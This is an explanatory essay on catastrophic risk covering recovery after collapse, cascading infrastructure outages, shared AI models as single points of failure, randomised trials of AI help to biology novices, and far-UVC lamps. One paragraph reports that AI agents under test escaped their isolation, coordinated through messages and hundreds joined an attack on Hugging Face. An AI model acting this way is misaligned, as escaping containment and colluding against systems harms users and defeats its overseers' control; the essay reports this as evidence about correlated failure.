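Few people have studied what would follow a worldwide collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* includes a joke that no university has a department for it. Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* appears in *How Worlds Collapse*, which combines theory with case studies of past societies.

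Rodriguez examined three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a more severe winter | Fairly unlikely |

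She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Her threshold is much higher than Hanson's, partly because the survivors in her scenario would be scattered. Hanson also thought scattered survivors might need to number in the thousands.

Her optimism rests largely on the number of separate groups. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each group, the chance is 45 per cent. As with backup sites, a shared threat such as a lingering germ would raise these chances.

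Leftover goods would give people time to learn to farm. Rodriguez estimates very roughly that existing supplies would last billions of people for several months to a year, but might last a much smaller population for a decade or more. More than a billion subsistence farmers already know how to grow food without much modern equipment, though some would lose their land, seeds or fertiliser.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) also argues that farming would probably survive or return. Survivors would remember that farming works, and modern crops are much more productive than the wild plants early farmers started with. But the climate of the last 10,000 years has been unusually stable. Humans with similar mental abilities to ours lived through three warm periods in the last 300,000 years and developed farming in only one. If survivors lost farming,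 they might have to wait a long time for suitable conditions to return.

Baum and colleagues, who include Hanson, are much less confident that industry would return if people lost it. They tentatively put the chance at about even. Industry began only once, in Britain. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced scholars and large trading networks but did not develop it. Historians still argue over whether Britain's success came mainly from cheap energy and expensive labour, from its scientific culture, or from both.

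Industry spread so quickly from Britain that nobody knows whether another country would have developed it independently. This single case is weak evidence about whether survivors of a catastrophe could industrialise again. Survivors would also already know that engines and electricity are possible, which the first inventors had to discover.

### Skills that disappear

Survivors might know that a machine is possible and still be unable to make it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes expeditions that failed because they lacked local knowledge. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters were able to live. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have books. She found most of the information the explorers had needed, or a close substitute, in a popular survival handbook. However, mastering a skill takes much longer than reading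 about it.

In 2004 Henrich argued that small populations can lose skills even without a catastrophe. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found old bone tools and fish bones there, but by the time Europeans arrived, the island's people no longer made bone tools or ate scaly fish. Henrich put their number at about 4,000.

In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do a little worse than their teacher, but a few do better, and a larger population will have more of these exceptional learners. In each generation, average skill changes by

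β(0.577 + ln N) − α

where N is the number of learners, α is the amount of skill typically lost in copying, and β measures how much learners vary. Skill declines when N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 8, people need a population of about 1,700 to maintain the skill. If it is 10, they need about 12,000. The more complex a skill is, the more people it takes to keep it alive.

Other researchers dispute this account of Tasmania. In 2006 Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life, and that the environment explains differences between hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. They may have given up fish because seals and other animals provided more fat for less effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that neither the models nor the archaeological evidence established that population size explains such changes. Henrich and others rejected their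 criticism. Whoever is right about the tools, it is encouraging that a few thousand people survived in isolation in Tasmania for about 10,000 years.

Large, rich countries can lose know-how too. Some American nuclear warheads contain a secret material called Fogbank. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989, but the government needed more about ten years later, when it decided to refurbish its W76 warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experienced staff had left.

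Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the old method of making Fogbank, but the material did not meet the required standard. They eventually discovered that modern purification removed an impurity from one ingredient. The original workers had not known that Fogbank required this impurity. Production resumed in 2008. An AI adviser might have suggested useful experiments, but it could not have looked up a fact that nobody had recorded.

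The engineers' task was unusually strict because the United States had stopped explosive nuclear tests and could not easily prove that a substitute would work. People rebuilding a water pump could try several materials and accept a worse one, but they would have to solve many such problems at once, without the specialists and laboratories that the weapons programme had.

### Fuel and metal for a second attempt

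Even a society that kept its knowledge might be short of easily reached fuel and ore. Baum and colleagues expect successive civilisations to become smaller, mainly because fossil fuels would be scarcer, but they have little confidence in this prediction.

Hanson had earlier written that depletion of natural resources would probably matter little, because economic growth does not seem to depend much on them. That evidence is less relevant to survivors cut off from trade, who would have to use what was nearby. Modern Japan can grow rich with little coal or oil of its own because it can import them.

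Metal would probably be the smaller problem. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 4 tonnes of steel for every living person. If 1 per cent of people survived and nine tenths of the steel rusted or was out of reach, each survivor would still have about 40 tonnes. Recycling scrap also takes less energy than making steel from ore. Survivors would still need furnaces hot enough to melt the scrap, and some alloys and electronic materials would be hard to separate.

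People could build water wheels and windmills and use them to generate electricity. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, and Brazil still makes millions of tonnes of iron with it each year. However, growing the wood for charcoal takes a lot of land. Britain mined about 60 million tonnes of coal in 1850. If a hectare of forest grows 4 tonnes of dry wood a year, replacing that coal would have required a forest roughly the size of Great Britain.

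Some accessible coal remains. Opencast mines in Wyoming still produce more coal each year than Britain did in 1850. Their operators use enormous machines to remove the rock above the coal, but a smaller society would need much less of it. Depletion therefore looks more likely to slow a second industrialisation, or confine it to favourable places, than to prevent it everywhere.

Scrap and books would help most if rebuilding began soon. Over 20,000 years, most exposed steel would rust, paper would decay, and crops that nobody planted could disappear. A long delay would let damaged soil recover, but the survivors' descendants might have to rediscover much of what their ancestors knew.

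### Eventual recovery and quick rebuilding

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that "recovery" has no standard definition, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once it regains technology just short of what could destroy it. Shulman's mature civilisation would have to go further and rebuild the defences meant to make it safe.

Prehistoric populations often took 100 to 500 years to recover from a decline. Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* gives an educated guess of about 5,000 years to get from hunting and gathering back to an industrial civilisation. It estimates that the move to early farming took roughly 500 to 2,000 years, reaching a preindustrial civilisation took about 2,500 more, and industrialising took another 500. Survivors who could still farm and had useful records could start from a much later stage.

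Some countries have industrialised much faster. Japan began subsidising imports of foreign technology in the 1870s, and its industrialisation was well under way by 1920. But it could buy foreign machines and sell silk abroad to help pay for them. China's later industrialisation also depended on trade with more advanced countries.

History therefore supports the hope that humanity would eventually recover, over generations if much of the world survived and perhaps over thousands of years if little did. But no small, isolated group is known to have rebuilt advanced industry.

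## Failures of systems in use, and what they share

Almost every country depends on distant suppliers for fuel, medicine and software. These links make people richer and help them through local disasters. They can also remove safety margins, because a fault in one place may stop work in many others. Existing systems have failed often enough to give some idea of how far a fault can spread.

### Efficiency and fragility

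Safety margins cost money. A hospital that keeps three months of medicines has to pay for the storeroom and throw away whatever expires. If a supplier can deliver every morning, the hospital saves money by keeping only a few days' stock, and on most days this does no harm. Better forecasts and faster deliveries make a small stock more attractive, so technical progress can save the hospital money while leaving it closer to running out.

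David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that this tendency could eventually destroy civilisation. In Bostrom's urn, the danger comes from a single black ball, but Manheim suggests that people could draw only white and grey balls and still end up with a pile that collapses. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

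Part of the reason is that the more parts a system cannot do without, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. The same arithmetic makes a large number of possible attackers dangerous. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, with a modern one, which may need satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers. If each input has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a farm with three essential inputs has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping, and a farm with 50 has a 39 per cent chance. Substitutes reduce this risk. The old farmer could often borrow a neighbour's horse, for example. If each of the 50 inputs had an independent and equally reliable substitute, the chance of stopping would be only 0.5 per cent. A complex farm can therefore be safer than a simple one if the farmer can replace whatever fails.

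Manheim accepts that his hypothesis is wrong if any of three assumptions is false. First, at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, must keep becoming more efficient in ways that make it less resilient. Second, economic growth must not make resources so plentiful that people can easily afford spare capacity. Third, weaknesses must stay hard to find, since engineers who knew exactly how a system would fail could add a backup for that failure.

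The technologies on Shulman's list might make the last two assumptions false. A town that could make pumps as easily as it copied files could keep plenty of spares, and AI could search software and supply chains for weak points. Manheim recognises that abundance or better fault-finding would change his conclusion, but he warns that intense competition could use up the extra resources. A company that spent heavily on spares might lose customers to one that spent nothing on them.

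Even if systems become fragile, civilisation would collapse only if three other conditions were also met. People would have to have no simpler system to go back to, because they had scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it had left. Failures would have to spread from one system to another or come from a single point of failure that many systems share. They would also have to be rare enough for people to build systems far more complex than they could repair or replace.

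Rare failures are dangerous because people may not be prepared for them. People who lose power once in 30 years may not keep the candles and paper records that people with monthly outages do. Manheim gives the example of a dairy farmer who manages his supplies with online software. If the servers failed, he might not know what feed he had or what he usually ordered. Moderate spending on safety can therefore make small failures rarer but the next large one worse. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet.

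He also expects companies to spend too little on resilience. A company can lose no more than everything it has. If its failure would cost its owners £10 million and everyone else £100 million, the owners have no financial reason to consider the £100 million. Resilience is therefore a public good. Like clean air, it benefits people who did not pay for it.

Manheim recommends investing directly in technologies that make systems more resilient, and considering how each new technology might fail before people depend on it. He also wants researchers to look for existing weaknesses and fix those that are cheap to fix. Global governance and limits on some technologies might also help, but Bostrom's preventive policing would not, because fragile systems can fail without anyone intending harm.

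### Accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally fail however careful their designers and operators are. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started but could not deliver water because workers had left valves closed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

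Perrow thought two properties of the power station had turned these small faults into a serious accident. It had complex interactions, meaning its parts affected one another in ways the designers had not planned and the operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning each event quickly led to the next, with little slack or time to think. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a muddle over timetables can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simpler ways, so engineers can more easily work out how it might fail.

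Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the design, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices do not always prevent them, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Such systems are also hard to manage, because staff need freedom to investigate strange problems but also need to follow orders instantly when there is no time to do so.

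Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had very good safety records despite being complex and tightly coupled, and credited much of this to constant training, overlapping responsibilities and a habit of reporting small mistakes. The accident at Three Mile Island was also less surprising than it first looked. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at a similar power station in Ohio, and the operators there had also reduced the emergency water supply. That reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania in time. Perrow's theory therefore helps identify where surprising accidents are likely, but it does not prove that nobody can prevent them.

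### A ten per cent fault in a three-stage chain

A fault can also cause losses far greater than the value of what failed. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, built a mathematical model of world production to explain why. One of their examples has three stages and is easier to follow with invented goods and larger numbers.

Suppose 1,000 people make water pumps in three stages. First, 200 miners produce 200 loads of copper. Then 700 workers turn half the copper into 100 motors. Finally, 100 workers use the motors and the remaining copper to make 100 pumps. A fault at the mine then cuts the copper each miner can produce by 10 per cent.

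At first nobody can change jobs or find another supplier. The mine splits its 180 loads equally between the motor factory and the pump factory, so they make 90 motors and 90 pumps. Of the factories' 800 workers, 80 now have nothing to do. Later, about 17 workers move to the mine, and production recovers to almost 98 pumps.

| | Before the fault | Soon after | Once workers have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
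| Miners | 200 | 200 | 217 |
| Loads of copper | 200 | 180 | 196 |
| Motors | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Pumps | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Idle workers | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The long-run loss is about 2 per cent because copper accounts for a fifth of the cost of a pump, and a tenth of a fifth is 2 per cent. The short-run loss is 10 per cent because nobody can make a pump without copper, however little the copper costs. In general, the long-run loss depends on how much people spend on the missing input, while the short-run loss can depend on the value of everything they make with it.

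The difference between short-run and long-run losses is larger for cheap parts with many uses. Elliott and Jackson value the world market for integrated circuits at about $500 billion, and the products that contain them at about $5 trillion. A 5 per cent fall in chip-making productivity would cost roughly $25 billion in the long run, while a 5 per cent shortage of chips could cost $250 billion in the short run.

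They also calculated what happens as supply chains become more complex. Suppose each input has a small, independent chance π of a fault that removes a share d of its output, and a typical product depends on S different inputs. The expected short-run loss, as a share of world output, is then about

dπS

If each input has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing a tenth of its output, the expected loss is 0.1 per cent for a product that needs ten inputs and 0.5 per cent for one that needs 50. The calculation assumes that faults are rare and that nobody can switch to another source or method. It leaves out the benefits of complexity, such as cheaper and better products.

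Cheaper transport leads countries to specialise more, so there are fewer factories of each kind where something could go wrong. But when one does stop, more of the world goes without its products, as would happen if the only supplier of the most advanced chip-making machines closed.

Companies often cannot see how much they depend on one supplier. Calvó López and Golub (2023) describe diamond-shaped supply networks, in which a company buys from several suppliers that all depend on the same one further up the chain. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single damaged factory. Toyota later traced its supplies through as many as ten layers of suppliers and found 400,000 items. Even so, in 2021 a fire at a factory owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas contributed to a shortage that may have cost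 the world's carmakers $110 billion.

The earthquake gives a rough check on the model. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues attributed less than 0.1 percentage points of Japan's lost growth to the damaged area but estimated the total loss at 0.47 points, so most of it came from disruption elsewhere.

However, people sometimes find substitutes much faster than expected. Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas before it stopped deliveries in 2022. Some forecasters had expected a complete cut-off to reduce Germany's output by 6 to 12 per cent, but it had a very mild recession. As Calvó López and Golub explain, companies switched fuels, importers bought liquefied gas, and customers could buy from companies that did not need Russian gas. Prices can also direct scarce parts to where they matter most, such as chips to carmakers instead of toymakers.

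Local production would reduce these losses only if it shortened supply chains, since factories in every town could still stop together if they all needed the same imported chip.

### Three large outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike updated its software that detects attacks on Windows computers, and millions of computers crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, while the software supplied only 20 values. In the tests and the first few rules, the last field accepted anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update contained the first rule that needed it, so the software tried to read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

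CrowdStrike's automatic checker for new rules also assumed that the software would supply 21 values, so it approved the update. The company then released it without first trying it on a small group of customers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Many had to be repaired by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its Windows software was back online within six days and about 99 per cent by 29 July.

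The features that made this software a good defence also made the mistake worse. It had deep access to each computer to stop attackers, and it received quick updates to recognise new attacks. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If the first stage had reached only 1 per cent of the affected computers and engineers had noticed the crashes before the next stage, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release also gives attackers more time to reach computers still waiting for the update.

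The second outage was a power cut in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The voltage in Spain's grid rose too high, and some power plants disconnected. Many of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid lost about 15 gigawatts of supply in five seconds, about 60 per cent of what Spain was using, and the power failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The Spanish government blamed both the grid operator's planning and power companies whose plants had not controlled the voltage as they should have, while the operator and the companies blamed each other.

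Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco. They restored power across Portugal's main grid in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 16. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires.

The third outage began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of a program that kept the internet addresses of one of its main databases up to date. One copy ran slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as part of a routine clean-up, which left the database in northern Virginia with no address. The database still worked, but other programs could not find it.

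AWS engineers restored the address in less than three hours. By then, other systems had built up such a backlog that they kept failing as they worked through it, so full recovery took about 15 hours. Banks, games and messaging services in many countries had problems. This was close to what Perrow had described, because the extra copies, which AWS had added to make the system more reliable, interacted in a way that nobody had expected.

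| Outage | Cause | Spread | Recovery | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Software expected a value that did not exist | 8.5 million computers | About 97% within six days | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Rising voltage disconnected power plants | Nearly 60 million people | 12 to 16 hours | About €1.6 billion in Spain |
| AWS, 2025 | Two copies of a program got out of step | Thousands of companies | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million for insurers |

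These estimates come from an insurance company, a Spanish business association and a firm that models cyber risk. They measure different things, so they do not show which outage did the most damage.

### Many users of one AI

AI could create similar dependence, because developers can copy one model almost without limit. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two companies that hire from the same applicants. Each company can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each company can do better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet the two can hire worse people overall than if both had used recruiters. If both use the algorithm and it underrates a good applicant, both will overlook her, though a separate recruiter might have noticed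 her.

This can happen even when the algorithm works normally. The danger is greater if its mistakes can stop an essential service. Suppose ten power companies each have their own control software, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. Switching to a shared AI model cuts each company's chance to 0.5 per cent, which halves the average number of failures. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year rises from practically zero to as much as 1 in 200, because one flaw can affect them all, just as a shared flaw can disable both a system and its backup.

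Buying AI models from different companies gives less protection against failure if the models make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used test questions and a hiring task, so it does not show how often models would fail together while running a power grid.

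Different models may also run on the same cloud. The AI search service Perplexity stopped working during the AWS outage, though nothing was wrong with its models. Software projects also depend on shared code. In 2016 a programmer removed an 11-line package from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Thousands of other projects used it, often without their developers knowing, and many failed to build until npm restored it about two hours later.

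Hugging Face is a similar hub for AI, where developers share models and data. An attacker who got inside could in principle reach a great many users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke in. The research group METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anyone who had assumed the agents were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of so many misbehaving together. But about 500 did not join, so similar agents do not always act alike. The agents may also have acted together more because they exchanged messages than because they were similar, in which case better isolation would have prevented much of the joint attack.

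### Why the damage stayed limited

None of these failures came close to collapsing civilisation. Engineers repaired most of the damage within hours or days, and almost everything outside the affected systems kept working. More than 99 per cent of Windows computers did not crash. Spain could draw power from its neighbours, and AWS customers could switch to other regions if they had prepared to do so.

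The repairs also left some systems stronger. CrowdStrike now tests every field of its detection rules and lets customers choose when to install them. AWS switched off the faulty address program worldwide until it could correct the fault. Small outages like these are some evidence against Manheim's fear that people will keep building on hidden weaknesses until it is too late, because each outage exposes a weakness while people can still fix it. Manheim notes that computer networks cope well when one part fails because engineers designed them to, but he worries that the engineers prepared only for the failures they expected.

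Spain recovered quickly partly because its equipment was undamaged. In September 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's electricity grid, and some residents waited about 11 months for power. The island had much the same technology as Spain and help from one of the richest countries in the world, but workers had to replace poles, cables and other equipment. A large transformer can take years to order and deliver. An attack that destroyed such equipment in many countries would cause a much longer blackout than the one in Spain.

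Repair also becomes harder when engineers depend on the system that has failed. In October 2021 a mistake during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres. The engineers' usual tools needed the network that had failed, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. Facebook was offline for about six hours.

Grid operators prepare for this problem by keeping some "black start" power plants, which can start without electricity from the grid. If AI came to run power stations and diagnose their faults, engineers would need a similar backup, such as a simple control system that worked without the AI and staff who still practised using it.

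### When linked failures could become global

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues offer a framework for when a failure could grow into a global catastrophe, which they define roughly as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity. It starts with a hazard, such as a war or a volcanic eruption. Amplification then makes the damage much larger than the hazard's direct effect. The amount of amplification depends on vulnerability, which they think is increasing as the world becomes more connected, less diverse and more dependent on advanced technology.

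The three could combine in the food supply. If a disaster ruined harvests in several countries, other governments might ban exports to protect their own people. The bans would raise prices further and encourage more governments to do the same. The world also relies heavily on a few kinds of grain and a few exporting countries, so importers might struggle to replace the lost supply. The shortage could then keep growing after the disaster ended, whereas the CrowdStrike and AWS outages shrank once engineers found the fault.

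Connections also protect people, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food from one with a good harvest. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each much less likely to fall, but if one falls they all do. Suppose each separate ladder has a 5 per cent chance of falling in a storm, and the tied ladders have a 1 per cent chance. Tying them reduces the average number that fall from five to one, but raises the chance of losing all 100 from almost nothing to 1 per cent. Tying the ladders is therefore better for limiting ordinary damage, but worse for keeping at least one standing.

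The framework also includes latent risk, which stays harmless until conditions change. For example, people might one day cool the Earth by spraying particles high into the atmosphere. If a war or economic collapse stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly when people were least able to cope. A technology that normally protects civilisation could make a collapse worse. The loss of simpler tools and skills is another latent risk, because it matters only when the modern ones fail.

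Arnscheidt and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is, and they acknowledge that their framework does not fully account for how catastrophes happen. The framework is most useful for identifying what would turn an ordinary outage into a catastrophe. Several essential systems would have to fail together, the damage would have to keep spreading, and people would have to be unable to find substitutes before food, water or medicine ran out.

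Outages alone can't show how likely that combination is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that each step from a local failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. An outage may show that a fault can spread quickly, but not that people would fail to stop it or recover from it.

A short record without a collapse cannot show that the risk is tiny. If linked failures had a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a global collapse every year, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of 30 years without one. Using the record alone to rule out a risk above one in a million per century, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 million years without a collapse. The CrowdStrike, Spanish and AWS outages were also all accidents, so they are poor evidence about deliberate attacks.

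## Trials of AI and other tools in attack and defence

Researchers can get better evidence by giving people or AI systems a harmless version of part of an attack to carry out and measuring how well they do, since staging a real attack would be irresponsible. They have run such tests in biology and computer security, and have begun testing some of the defences on Shulman's list.

### Novices in a laboratory

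AI was good at written biology questions by early 2025. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner also has to handle laboratory equipment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help beginners use it.

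The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that causes no known disease. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

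| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the trial's main measure, in the first row, only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

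The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are better evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

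The trial's conditions differed from those a real attacker would face. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and let people do the tasks separately. But they banned study at home and ended the trial after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could keep trying for years.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Tests on a computer have found a much larger benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models often did even better alone. On one virology test, experts scored 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices evidently failed to get the best answers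 out of the models or to recognise them.

One explanation for the weaker laboratory result is that beginners lack skills they can learn only by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and at RAND, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The researchers looked at one of the core tasks, for which 60 people in the AI group had requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so poor practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

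The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

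The distinction matters because developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than beginners can gain practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, similarly found that recent models had improved mainly on difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks, while many easier tests were no longer informative. But by November 2026, no group appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

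Experts may gain more than novices, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In 2024 OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though either gain could have been due to chance. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but even their best plans had flaws. Both tests were exercises on paper, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts.

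If AI made people much better at laboratory work, the risk of an attack would rise by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. Given that result, they thought the chance of an outbreak caused by people would be twice as high. Most people who could make a dangerous germ would never want to, and those who wanted to would face other obstacles.

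### Lamps and filters

Shulman expected sterilisation and physical barriers to stop germs from spreading. Far-ultraviolet lamps are a promising example. They emit light at about 222 nanometres, which disables germs in the air and on surfaces. This light appears safe for skin and eyes within the recommended limits, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on.

Engineers measure such lamps in equivalent air changes per hour. A lamp that provides ten removes live germs as fast as replacing the room's air with clean air ten times an hour. In earlier experiments, far-ultraviolet light provided roughly 35 to 184 equivalent changes an hour for airborne bacteria, and in one occupied room it provided 1,480 for a virus. Adding 35 equivalent changes an hour to a room with well-mixed air and two ordinary air changes an hour would cut the live germs in the air by about 95 per cent.

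*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether far-UVC lamps would keep people well. The study followed residents of 12 Danish care homes from November 2024 to April 2025. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in residents' rooms too, and the other ten carried on as usual.

| | Usual care | Lamps in common rooms | Lamps in common and residents' rooms |
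|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Residents | 470 | 76 | 89 |
| Infections treated in hospital | 600 | 12 | 78 |
| Rate relative to usual care, adjusted for age | 1 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 95% interval | | 0.04 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 2.07 |

The lamps probably did not cause the whole 88 per cent fall in infections at one home, because a home with lamps in more places did much worse. The researchers had not assigned the homes at random, and with only one home in each lamp group they could not separate the effect of the lamps from anything else unusual about that home. Staff in the more successful home cleaned the common rooms every day, while staff in the other cleaned them weekly. The infections also included some that come from a person's own bacteria, which lamps cannot prevent. The research team's listed affiliations include the company that made the lamps.

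Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the better-controlled trials they cite are less encouraging. A randomised trial of an older kind of germicidal ultraviolet lamp in common rooms found only 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections. A systematic review of air treatment, which included trials in private homes, offices and a hospital ward, found no clear evidence that it prevented respiratory infections.

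In 2024 Australian researchers reported a randomised trial of air purifiers in the bedrooms of 135 care home residents. Fewer residents became ill while they had working filters, but in the main analysis the difference could have been due to chance.

A stronger test of far-ultraviolet light is under way. The protocol *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a trial that randomly assigns sections of care homes to working lamps or to identical-looking ones that emit only visible light. Neither residents nor staff know which kind they have. The researchers will compare infections over three years.

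### From one room to a city

A lamp can clean nearly all the air in a room and still prevent few infections, because people catch germs at close range before the lamp can act, or in places that have no lamps. Equipment also works only if people leave it running, and Kristensen and colleagues found that somebody had unplugged a few of theirs.

Suppose each person with a new disease would normally infect three others. If a share s of infections happens in protected rooms, and protection prevents a share e of those, each person will infect

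3(1 − se)

others. The outbreak shrinks only when this number is below one.

| Share of infections that happen in protected rooms | New infections per person if protection prevents 95% | New infections per person if protection prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 1.01 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 1.65 |

Even lamps that prevented 95 per cent of infections in the places they covered would have to cover the places where just over 70 per cent of infections happen to stop this disease on their own. Lamps that prevented only 50 per cent could not stop it alone even if they covered everywhere, but they could slow it, and could stop it in combination with masks and vaccines. Lamps would not help against a germ that spreads through food, water or insects.

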